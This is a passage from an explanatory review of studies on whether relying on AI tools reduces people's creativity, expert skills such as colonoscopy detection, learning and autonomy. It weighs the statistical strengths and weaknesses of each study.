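In *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, Mikeda proposes instead that routine AI use redistributes metacognitive effort, so that people practise anticipating what the AI will do and controlling the surface of the work, but get less support for judging whether an idea is original. A test that only counts ideas could miss this change. Liu and colleagues' experiment provides a small check, because students also picked the most creative use on their own lists. On day 7, former ChatGPT users chose about as well as the others, so five days of use had not noticeably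 harmed this judgement.

### When everyone loses access at once

Experiments rarely last long enough to test whether the effect grows, so researchers might learn more from events that cut off many regular users at once. In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to how it handled personal data. The users had not chosen to stop, which removes one source of bias. Researchers could, for example, compare Italian entries to design contests before, during and after the block with entries from Spain, where people still had access.

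But this comparison would measure the value of having ChatGPT. If Italian designs got worse during the block, that might only be because the designers had lost the tool's help. Measuring an after-effect would require comparing past users with similar people who had never used ChatGPT. Italians had chosen for themselves whether to use it before the block, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The block also came only four months after ChatGPT's release, too soon for anyone to have depended on it for years, and people could get round it with software that hides their location.

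A company that assigns AI accounts by lottery and later loses the service would provide a better test, because chance would have decided who became a former user. Sun and colleagues mention that Chinese developers could reach OpenAI's models through a programming interface until OpenAI suspended the service in 2024. A Chinese firm could have assigned access by lottery, kept the losers without AI until the suspension, and then compared the two groups when neither had it. The firm would also have had to stop the former users from switching to a Chinese chatbot.

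### The erosion hypothesis

The most detailed argument that the effect grows over time is Gupta and Shabista's "generative capacity erosion hypothesis", though they have no data of their own. Under this hypothesis, people who let AI supply ideas get less practice at producing them. They also become less tolerant of the uncertain early stage of creative work, credit the AI for successes that might have built their confidence, and lose opportunities to learn which ideas are good. As their own ability weakens, the AI's help becomes relatively more valuable, so they use it more and practise even less.

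Gupta and Shabista predict that, over two years, unaided divergent thinking will fall more in heavier users of creative AI tools than in lighter users who started with the same scores, and that less unaided practice will account for the difference. They also predict that heavier users will lose more confidence in their creativity, and that brain scans will show less grey matter or weaker connections in regions linked to creative thought.

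The first prediction would be false if a large study found, with a small margin of error, that heavy and light users' unaided scores changed by nearly the same amount over two years. If heavy users declined despite practising as much as light users, the proposed mechanism would be wrong. The other two predictions are less decisive, because people can lose confidence while their ability stays the same, and a difference in a brain scan would not by itself show that anyone had fewer ideas.

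Some parts of the hypothesis are too vague to test. Gupta and Shabista expect novices to be more vulnerable because their skills are less secure, but add that experts may be vulnerable too because they practise less, so almost any pattern of results would fit. They also propose to follow people whose AI use varies naturally, which reintroduces self-selection even if everyone starts with the same score.

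Findings on two earlier technologies are mixed. Research on satellite navigation found that people who relied on it more over three years had a steeper decline in spatial memory. But a 1986 meta-analysis found no significant harm to pupils' arithmetic where teachers had introduced calculators thoughtfully.

The existing experiments provide little evidence for or against the hypothesis. Using ChatGPT for five days did not measurably reduce the quality of students' ideas, but five days may be far too short for a skill to fade. Kumar and colleagues' participants did worse after only six minutes of AI strategies. People don't lose a skill that quickly, so suppression, tiredness or leftover habits must explain most of that result. Neither experiment varied how long people used AI, so neither could detect whether the effect grows with longer use.

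The hypothesis is also about creative ability, but the strongest sign of a lasting effect in Liu and colleagues' data is the similarity of people's ideas. A group could keep all its creative ability and still converge on the same few ideas, and testing the four predictions would not reveal this. A two-year study would therefore need to compare people's ideas with one another as well as score them. To tell erosion from suppression, it would also need to test people again after several weeks of working without AI.

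## Do experts lose skills they already had?

Testing for deskilling requires records from before AI arrived, which few workplaces have. Many hospitals have these records for colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel, and it has become the best-studied case.

In a colonoscopy, the doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the bowel, then draws it slowly back while searching the lining on a screen. The doctor is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer over five to ten years and can usually be removed on the spot. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), doctors miss 10 to 20% of adenomas, sometimes when the growth is in plain view on the screen. AI detection software analyses the live video and marks anything that looks like a polyp (any growth on the lining, precancerous or not),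 and the doctor decides what to do about it.

The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. A doctor who finds adenomas in 30 of 100 patients has a rate of 30%, whether each of those patients had one or five. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer in the following years.

A box drawn on a video is a much simpler AI answer than a business plan, so these results may not carry over to skills such as planning strategy. But unlike the creativity experiments, these studies follow professionals through months of real work.

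### Before and after AI in four Polish clinics

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The AI switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did many examinations unaided. In unaided examinations, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in about the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) in about the three months after.

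The rate fell by six percentage points from 28.4%, a relative fall of about 21%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the relative fall could be as small as 6% or as large as 37%. People often misstate the size of this fall. For example, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) write in a letter to the journal that performance "fell by 6·0%", which would have taken the rate to only 26.7%.

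Budzyń and colleagues also report the result as an odds ratio, adjusted for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding. The odds of finding an adenoma are the probability of finding one divided by the probability of not finding one, so a detection rate of 28.4% gives odds of 0.284/0.716, or about 0.40. After adjustment, the odds in the later period were 0.69 times the earlier odds (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), so chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall.

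But the AI wasn't the only thing that changed at the clinics. On 1 January 2022, early in the later period, Poland suspended its bowel screening programme, and the clinics gave the freed appointments to patients on their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study, including those with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex, and the reason for the examination wasn't recorded in 37% of cases. The doctors may also have been more rushed, although some of the extra examinations presumably replaced screening appointments that the study didn't count. The researchers can't check whether the doctors rushed, because nobody recorded how long they spent searching the bowel.

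The examinations with AI add to the doubt. In the later months, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these, lower than their rate without AI in the autumn, though chance could explain the difference. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. The later rates, both with and without AI, could be low because the later patients had fewer adenomas, or because the doctors had become less attentive and the AI made up for only part of the loss.

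A group of clinics that never had AI would have helped to separate these explanations. A much larger American study had one. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the US veterans' health service randomly chose which of its facilities would receive detection software. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 without it. The change at the facilities without the software shows how much rates drifted for other reasons, which is unknown for the Polish clinics.

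The fall in Poland was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. Rates also fell furthest at the clinics where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why some clinics' rates fell more than others, but it is a weaker explanation for the fall in the overall average, because the researchers did not select the clinics for their high rates.

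Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had decades of practice, and the study includes only about 39 AI-assisted examinations per doctor. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. They cite one experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Both effects are changes in attention, which a doctor could presumably reverse. This would be suppression rather than erosion, in the terms used earlier for creative work.

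### After the AI had gone, in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics. Between 2021 and 2025, they performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Six of the doctors were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each, and seven were less experienced. Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

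The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and in 27.2% after it had gone. The odds ratio was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Since the interval includes 1, the result is compatible with no change at all. It is also compatible with a substantial fall, which becomes clear when the odds are turned back into detection rates:

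odds before AI = 0.283/0.717 ≈ 0.394

lower end: 0.394 × 0.76 ≈ 0.300, a detection rate of 0.300/1.300 ≈ 23%

upper end: 0.394 × 1.12 ≈ 0.442, a detection rate of 0.442/1.442 ≈ 31%

A fall from 28% to 23% would be nearly as large as the one in Poland. The best estimate is a fall of about one point, but six doctors and roughly 2,100 unaided examinations are too few to rule out a much larger one.

The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. The Polish interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89 and the Norwegian one from 0.76 to 1.12, so a true odds ratio of 0.8, for example, would fit both. By a rough calculation, if the true effect were the same in both countries, the two estimates would differ by at least this much by chance about 7% of the time.

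The Norwegian estimate is also not adjusted for changes in the patients. In the last phase, 8% of the experienced doctors' patients had come for a check after an earlier polyp or cancer, down from 11% in the first. These patients are the most likely to have new polyps, so the drop in their share may explain some of the one-point fall. Three of the six experienced doctors found fewer polyps than before, and three found more. As in Poland, there was no group of doctors who never used AI, so improvement over the months could hide a small loss of skill, or the reverse.

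### Why the results might differ

The two studies tested experienced doctors under different conditions:

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 19 | 6 |
| What counted as a detection | at least one adenoma or cancer | at least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Rate before AI, unaided | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Rate with AI | 25.3% | 26.7% |
| Later rate, unaided | 22.4% | 27.2% |
| Were doctors still using AI in other examinations? | yes | no |

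The starting rates are almost identical but count different things. The Norwegian figure includes polyps that would never have become cancer and leaves out adenomas smaller than 5 millimetres. If doctors who use AI become worse at spotting only the smallest growths, the decline would not show up in the Norwegian figure. There is a hint of this in the Polish data, where doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas (those that are larger or more abnormal) per examination before AI and 0.063 afterwards. However, these growths are so rare that the study could have missed a moderate change.

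Pedersen and colleagues give more weight to whether the AI was still in use. The Polish doctors switched between days with the software and days without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any effect should be stronger when doctors are still using the AI, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest it may fade once they stop. The experienced doctors' last-phase examinations came about four months after their AI-assisted ones on average, so averaging their results could have hidden a dip in the first week or two.

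Evidence from Japan makes this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so doctors there also switched between working with and without it. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. But doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time, which could hide a loss of skill. Responding to critics of the study in *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura writes that research on deskilling in colonoscopy varies too much in its methods for firm conclusions.

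Another difference is how much the doctors had relied on the AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with it than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have disliked the software and not used it effectively. If they paid little attention to its boxes, they had little chance to become dependent on them, and their results can't show what happens to experts who do benefit. In a Danish trial that Zhang and colleagues describe, experienced doctors did benefit, finding adenomas in 59.9% of examinations with AI and 47.3% without it. The American veterans' study found gains even among doctors who already had very high detection rates.

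It is harder to say whether the Polish doctors benefited. Their rate with AI was 2.9 points higher than on days without it in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than before they started using AI. Budzyń and colleagues infer that trials may exaggerate what AI adds, because using AI at other times has weakened the doctors in the unaided comparison. That effect can't explain the gain in the veterans' study, where the comparison facilities had not received the software.

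Those facilities would also have been a good place to test for deskilling. Researchers could have switched the software off for a few months and compared its former users with doctors who had never had it. But the veterans' health service bought the software for all its facilities because of the results, so the comparison group no longer exists.

AI may also improve related skills. In *Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use*, Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026) studied software that tells doctors what kind of polyp they are looking at, which a laboratory can later confirm. They tracked diagnoses with and without the software at a Montreal hospital from 2021 to 2025 and report that doctors became better at identifying polyps. They attribute this to the software's immediate feedback, but doctors who classify polyps for four years may improve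 even without AI.

### Measured losses in other professions

Outside colonoscopy, few researchers have tested experts before and after they used AI. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed research on AI in medical diagnosis, using searches up to August 2026. Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The best evidence from other professions is about older forms of automation.

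The clearest example comes from accountants. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team. The accountants had used an automated system, without AI, for more than ten years. When they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They had used the system for far longer than three months, and they lost it completely, so they couldn't have been saving their effort for days when it was running. But no one had tested what each accountant could do at the start, so it is difficult to separate what they had forgotten from what newer staff had never learned.

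Pilots have relied on automation for even longer. The 2026 review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats aviation as the best-established precedent for deskilling. It cites research in which pilots largely kept their manual skills but became worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. In their reply to letters about the Polish study, however, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite research in which heavy automation weakened pilots' manual skills. The findings may differ because some pilots fly by hand much more often than others. If the first result is typical, a test of how smoothly a pilot lands would not measure the skills that decline most.

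On skill loss among software engineers, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* finds only data collected by companies and engineers' own reports. Lenharo's article also covers an experiment with 52 engineers, but the experiment tested what they learned from a new task, not whether they lost skills they already had.

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), by Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, is the most detailed study of experts who feel that AI is eroding their skill. It covers a year at a North American hospital system that had begun using AI to draft radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. The researchers held interviews, workshops and sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked. The 42 participants included doctors, physicists and the specialists who calculate doses. Planning became 15% faster, but after a few months staff began to make remarks such as "My intuition is rusting",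 and some feared becoming bystanders in their own practice.

Ehsan and colleagues conclude that the clinicians' manual skills had atrophied. Their evidence is mostly what the clinicians told them, and the only test without AI was an informal one with a couple of the dose specialists. Some of the remarks are also about how carefully the clinicians check the AI's plans. A specialist who admits "I approve too quickly" might still draw up an excellent plan by herself. The interviews are better evidence of how the work had changed, and researchers could use them to choose which skills to test.

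### What professionals fear

Surveys show that many professionals expect to lose skills, but the share depends heavily on the question. In a 2026 survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells information services to hospitals, 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses were concerned about deskilling from over-reliance on AI (*Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*). According to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*, the survey's definition of deskilling combined relying too much on AI with losing skill as a result. Someone worried only about colleagues accepting wrong answers could therefore have said yes.

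EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* reports that 88% of doctors in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey were at least mildly apprehensive about losing skills through AI. Diagnostic Imaging describes a survey in which 39% of clinicians worried about over-reliance and a resulting loss of skills. Among 124 doctors who took part in the veterans' colonoscopy study, only a quarter worried about relying on the software too much, and nearly 78% said they liked using it.

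These surveys measured people's fears, and a doctor can worry about her profession without having noticed any change in herself. Her own impression would not be conclusive either. The Polish doctors' average detection rate fell by a fifth: they found adenomas in about 22 of every 100 patients, down from about 28. An individual doctor would have found a drop of that size hard to notice, because she could not see on the screen which adenomas she had missed.

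## Do people learn less when AI gives them the answers?

Beginners have no earlier skill to lose, so comparing their performance before and after using AI, as studies of experienced doctors do, would reveal little about them. Researchers instead test people without AI and compare the scores of those who learned with it and those who learned without it. If those who learned with AI score lower, they may have learned less. They may also have given up sooner, which some recent experiments measure separately.

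### Fifteen minutes of ready answers

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. (A different team wrote *When ChatGPT is gone*.) In the first, 354 people tried 15 fraction problems. Of these, 191 had a sidebar assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5 for the first 12 problems, and the other 163 worked alone. The researchers had given the assistant each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Anyone who got a problem wrong saw the correct solution. Everyone did the last three problems without AI.

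On those three problems, the former AI users solved 57%, compared with 74% for the people who had worked alone. But this 17-point gap is probably too large, because the researchers removed many of the weakest people from the group that worked alone and kept similar people in the AI group. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 who had AI. Someone who couldn't do fractions would miss the three-problem minimum if she worked alone, but could meet it with AI by copying three answers.

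A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that everyone the researchers excluded would have got all three test problems wrong. With those people put back, the scores would be:

worked alone: 74% × 120/163 ≈ 54%

had AI: 57% × 185/191 ≈ 55%

In the extreme case, the gap would disappear. But some of the excluded people may have been good at fractions and only failed the attention check. If the excluded group would have solved 20% of the test problems, the gap would be about four points.

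Liu and colleagues designed the second experiment to avoid this problem. Its 667 participants first did three easy fraction problems without help, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude, this time leaving out 41 people from each group. The group without AI also had a sidebar showing solutions they had already seen, which disappeared when the other group lost the assistant. People who had used AI solved 71% of the test problems, and the others solved 77%. This gap is about a third as large as the one in the first experiment, but if AI use had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large only about 2% of the time.

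The people who worked alone probably improved through practice, since a quarter of an hour with a chatbot can't have made the other adults forget the fractions they had learned at school. In both experiments, one of the three test problems was identical to an earlier one, which gave an advantage to anyone who had worked it out minutes before instead of copying the answer.

After the second experiment, the AI users reported how they had used the assistant. Their results on the test differed widely:

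| Use of the AI | People | Problems solved | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 189 (61%) | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 (27%) | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 37 (12%) | 89% | 7% |
| Had no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who took direct answers did worst, but they chose to use the AI that way, so the comparison can't show that taking answers was the cause. People who ignored the assistant also chose to, and they scored 12 points higher than people who had no AI, despite doing much the same work. This is presumably because people who turn down help tend to be better at fractions or keener on them. The groups did not differ clearly on the three easy problems at the start, but a test that short could miss real differences in ability.

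The random assignment allows a better estimate. If having the AI made no difference to people who asked it for hints or ignored it, the whole six-point gap must come from the 61% who took answers. The effect on them would then be 6/0.61, or about 10 points. That is slightly less than the 12 points by which they trailed the people without AI. If hints helped some people, the loss among those who took answers would be larger. The estimate is also imprecise, because the six-point gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points.

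### Giving up

Participants earned the same fee whether they solved a problem, got it wrong or skipped it, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone has stopped persisting. Persistence matters because people who keep working at difficult problems tend to learn more in the long run. In the first experiment, people who had used AI skipped 20% of the test problems, compared with 11% for people who had worked alone, though the uneven exclusions could have inflated this difference too. In the second experiment, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

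The third experiment provides clearer evidence. Its 201 participants read pairs of short texts that disagreed, for example about whether video gaming is a sport, and chose how one author would probably respond to the other. Some used AI for the first five questions, and everyone answered the last three without it. Those who had used AI got 76% of the last three right, compared with 89% for the others, and skipped 8%, compared with 1%. Any answer within five seconds counted as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time. The researchers had excluded slightly more people from the AI group, but the gaps remained when they evened up the groups by dropping the AI group's two lowest scorers.

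Skipped problems counted as wrong answers, which explains part of the lower scores. Even if former AI users would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would account for 9 points of the 17-point gap in the first experiment, 3 of the 6 in the second and 7 of the 13 in the third. At least roughly half of each gap came from people who tried a problem and got it wrong.

Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two reasons why AI might make people give up. People used to getting answers within seconds may find unaided work slow and tiring by comparison, and people who never struggle with a problem don't discover what they can do. Participants may also have been annoyed at losing a useful tool and seen no reason to work harder for the same money. In the last two experiments, the people without AI also lost a sidebar, but it had held only old solutions or general tips.

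The sessions took about 13 to 15 minutes, and the test came as soon as participants lost access to the AI, with no later follow-up. Liu and colleagues warn that the effects of daily use could build up over months or years and become hard to reverse, but they acknowledge not knowing whether even the effect they measured lasts for hours. Skipping a few more problems at the end of a short online task doesn't show that someone has become less persistent in general.

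### Pupils and programmers

School pupils have more reason to care about what they learn. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested AI in ordinary maths classes. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with their textbook and notes, a second also had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a tutor based on the same model. The researchers gave the tutor the correct solutions and instructed it to give hints instead of answers. All the pupils then took an exam without any aids.

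An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that pupils with the open chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, while pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the open-chatbot pupils scored 17% lower than those who never had AI, and the tutor's pupils scored about the same. These are relative differences. If the pupils without AI had averaged 40 marks in practice and 60 in the exam, for example, the averages would be:

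| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 40 | 60 |
| Open chatbot | 59 | 50 |
| Guided tutor | 91 | about 60 |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used the open chatbot as a "crutch". The pupils seem not to have realised how little they were learning. Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where some of the researchers work, reports that AI users, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. A pupil who has just done well on a page of exercises has reason to think she understands them.

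The tutor prevented the loss, but its pupils learned no more than those with a textbook, despite doing more than twice as well during practice. So success with AI is a poor measure of learning even when the AI gives good help. The experiment also can't show that hints alone prevented the loss. The tutor had the correct solutions, so its help was probably more accurate than the open chatbot's, and pupils may learn less from a chatbot that makes mistakes.

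Professional programmers also learned less with AI when they had to use an unfamiliar tool. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who wrote Python code at least once a week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, and could consult written instructions and search the web. A randomly chosen half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Immediately afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

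Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. Shen and Tamkin also call the gap 17%, but their figure of 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15%. Either way, the loss is substantial after less than an hour's work. The programmers with AI were not reliably faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But all of them finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 without AI ran out of time.

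The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical AI user ran into one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught people what the quiz later tested. Nobody in the experiment had used Trio before, so the AI users' lower scores reflect a failure to learn rather than the "erosion" of skills that Shen and Tamkin describe.

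The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into groups by how they had worked. Twelve relied on the assistant to write or repair their code, and their groups averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. The other twelve asked for explanations or asked only about concepts, and their groups averaged between 65% and 86%. But each group had only two to seven members, and people again chose how to use the AI. The largest group, seven programmers who asked only about concepts, averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. Like the pupils with the tutor, they seem to have avoided a loss without gaining much.

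Participants in online experiments can use AI even when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings reduced this only to about a quarter. For the main experiment, Shen and Tamkin recruited people on a different platform, where screen recordings from further pilots had shown participants following the rules. Liu and colleagues asked their participants not to use AI on the test, and required answers as fractions to discourage calculators, but some people may have ignored the request. The experiments overstate the harm from AI if people who had worked alone cheated more often, and understate it if former AI users did.

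### Forty-five days later

In all these experiments, people took the test soon after using the AI. Barcaui, in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, waited 45 days before testing them. He gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT, while the rest used course notes, textbooks and ordinary web searches. On a surprise multiple-choice test, the ChatGPT group got 57.5% of the questions right and the others got 68.5%. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, though similar numbers dropped out of each group.

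Barcaui concludes that ChatGPT users forgot the material faster, but he didn't test the students when they gave their presentations. The ChatGPT users may have learned less to begin with and then forgotten at the same rate as the other group. The paper's chart shows their memory fading faster only because Barcaui assumes that both groups knew everything on the first day.

It's also unclear what the test measured. According to the paper, each student received one topic to present, but the test covered all the topics. Many questions would then have been about topics that a student had only heard classmates present, so it is hard to see how using ChatGPT to prepare one talk could lower someone's overall score by 11 points. According to another passage, everyone studied all the topics, which would make the result easier to understand.

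The ChatGPT group reported studying for 3.2 hours on average, compared with 5.8 for the others, which may explain much of the 11-point gap. Barcaui estimates that 6.5 points would remain if both groups had studied for the same time, and takes this as evidence that AI also made each hour less effective. But the margins of error for the two adjusted averages are wide enough that the remaining gap could be zero. The averages and spreads for study time also imply a test statistic of almost 11, but the paper reports 4.92. The experiment therefore makes a lasting loss plausible but doesn't establish its size or cause. It also didn't measure anything the ChatGPT group learned in the 2.6 hours they saved.

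### When people learned from AI

In one workplace study, people who had used AI did better than others even when it stopped working. Brynjolfsson and Li (2024), in *The Economics of Generative AI*, summarise their research with Lindsey Raymond on more than 5,000 customer-support agents. About 1,300 of the agents received an assistant that suggested replies while they chatted with customers. The assistant was trained on past conversations, so it could pass on what the most successful agents did. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. Agents with access solved 14% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced or least productive solved up to 35% more.

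During the assistant's occasional outages, agents who had been using it still outperformed those who had never had it. *Generative AI at Work* (2025) found that chats were about 10 to 15% shorter with the assistant running than before agents had it, and about 15 to 25% shorter during large outages. The improvement during outages also grew with experience of the AI. Agents who lost it after one month were hardly faster than before they first had it, but those who lost it after three months were clearly faster. If relying on the assistant had eroded their skill, the improvement should have shrunk with longer use.

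Only agents who had followed many of the assistant's suggestions from the start became faster during outages. This suggests that agents learned by trying its replies and seeing how customers reacted, though people who readily take suggestions may learn faster anyway. In the fraction experiment, by contrast, the people who took most from the AI did worst without it. Once they copied an answer, they had nothing more to do on that problem, whereas an agent who used a suggested reply still had to deal with the customer's next message.

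The outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, so they don't show what agents would remember after a month without the assistant. They were also rare, and the chats during them may have been easier than usual. The researchers could measure only how long those chats lasted, and a short chat may mean a worse answer. Beginners gained most while the assistant was running, but the outage results combine agents of all experience levels, so they don't directly show that beginners kept what they had learned. The best agents gained little from the assistant, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

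People can also learn maths from hints written by AI. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised problems in four areas of maths with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors or no hints. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's hints and by 1.85% without hints. ChatGPT's hints produced larger gains than the human ones in every area, but chance could explain the difference. The experiment was too small to support the title's claim that the two kinds of hints are equally good.

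AI support may also improve study habits. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that an AI mentoring programme helped disadvantaged students regulate their own learning. The programme barred the AI from giving answers and had it focus on strategy and reflection. Self-regulation is related to persistence, so this result counts against the worry that AI makes people give up. The paper calls for longer follow-up to see whether the benefit lasts.

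Sometimes AI helps people do a task without changing their own skills. Shen and Tamkin describe research in which consultants without technical training used AI for data science. The consultants could do more with AI, but they lost their new abilities when they no longer had it. The researchers compared the AI to an "exoskeleton", which strengthens its wearer only while it is on.

### Why the results differ

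Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the help people received and in what everyone else was doing:

| Learners | What the AI provided | What the others had | Unaided result for AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults doing fractions | Full answers on request | Practice, with corrections | 6 points lower |
| School pupils | Open chatbot | Textbook and notes | 17% lower |
| School pupils | Hints from a guided tutor | Textbook and notes | About the same |
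| Programmers | Code or explanations, as they chose | Instructions and web search | About 15 points lower |
| Business students | Whatever they asked for | Notes, books and web search | 11 points lower |
| Support agents | Suggested replies | Usual work and coaching | Shorter chats |
| People practising maths | Written hints | No hints | Larger gains |

Most of the losses occurred when people could get a finished answer, and most of the gains when the AI gave advice or explained something. But an explanation may also contain the answer. ChatGPT's maths hints came from worked solutions, which show each step to the result. Learning probably depends on whether the learner follows the steps, and a chatbot can't guarantee that, because a pupil may skip the explanation and copy the last line. Only the experiment with school pupils randomly assigned people to different kinds of AI help, and those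 kinds may also have differed in accuracy.

AI is also more likely to reduce learning when it replaces practice than when it adds to it. Barcaui's ChatGPT group studied for just over half as long as the others. Programmers who had the assistant write their code did not encounter the errors from which others learned how Trio works. The support agents, however, handled a full day's conversations whether or not they used AI, so its suggestions added to their practice. They could also see from the customer's response whether a suggestion had worked.

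The same amount of learning with AI can also look like a loss or a gain, depending on how much help the comparison group gets. In the fraction experiments, people without AI saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. In the experiment on ChatGPT's maths hints, the comparison group had no hints. A chatbot that helps pupils with nobody to ask may therefore reduce learning for pupils who would otherwise have a good teacher.

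Some trials have no comparison group without AI. Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* describes an experiment in a Python course where every student has the same chatbot, which guides them without giving answers, and only the order of the practice problems differs. This can show which order works better, but not whether students would learn more without the chatbot.

An immediate test exaggerates the harm if people recover overnight, but it can also miss harm that takes time to appear. Barcaui draws on research into "desirable difficulties", which are ways of studying that make practice harder but help people remember more later. For example, a student who tries to recall a formula before looking it up usually does worse at first than one who rereads it, but remembers it for longer. The pupils with the guided tutor matched the others in the exam, but they might have fallen behind a month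 later if the hints had made practice too easy.

Longer studies don't necessarily resolve this, because a long course with AI may still end with a test on the last day. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no reliable difference between shorter and longer periods of AI use, but length of use is separate from the delay before the test. Liu, Bastani, and Shen and Tamkin tested people soon after practice, and Barcaui tested them only at 45 days, so none of these studies can distinguish learning less from forgetting faster.

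## When does relying on AI reduce a person's autonomy?

A pupil who learns less because she practises with AI may still have as much autonomy, depending on what autonomy involves.

### Authenticity, agency and competence

Bengio and colleagues divide autonomy into authenticity and agency. A person is authentic if her values and motives are her own rather than the product of manipulation or deception. She has agency if she has the ability, opportunity and freedom to act on her choices. Both depend on competence, which covers understanding, planning and self-control.

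The furniture manager could fall short in any of these ways. Suppose she took over the company to keep its workers in their jobs. If the chatbot's praise for luxury gradually leads her to care more about prestige than jobs, without her realising it, she loses some authenticity. If she still cares most about the jobs, but her director makes her follow whatever the AI recommends, she lacks agency. If she is free to choose but can't see that moving upmarket will mean redundancies, she lacks competence. That also weakens her authenticity and agency, because she can't properly endorse a plan she doesn't understand or use it to get what she wants.

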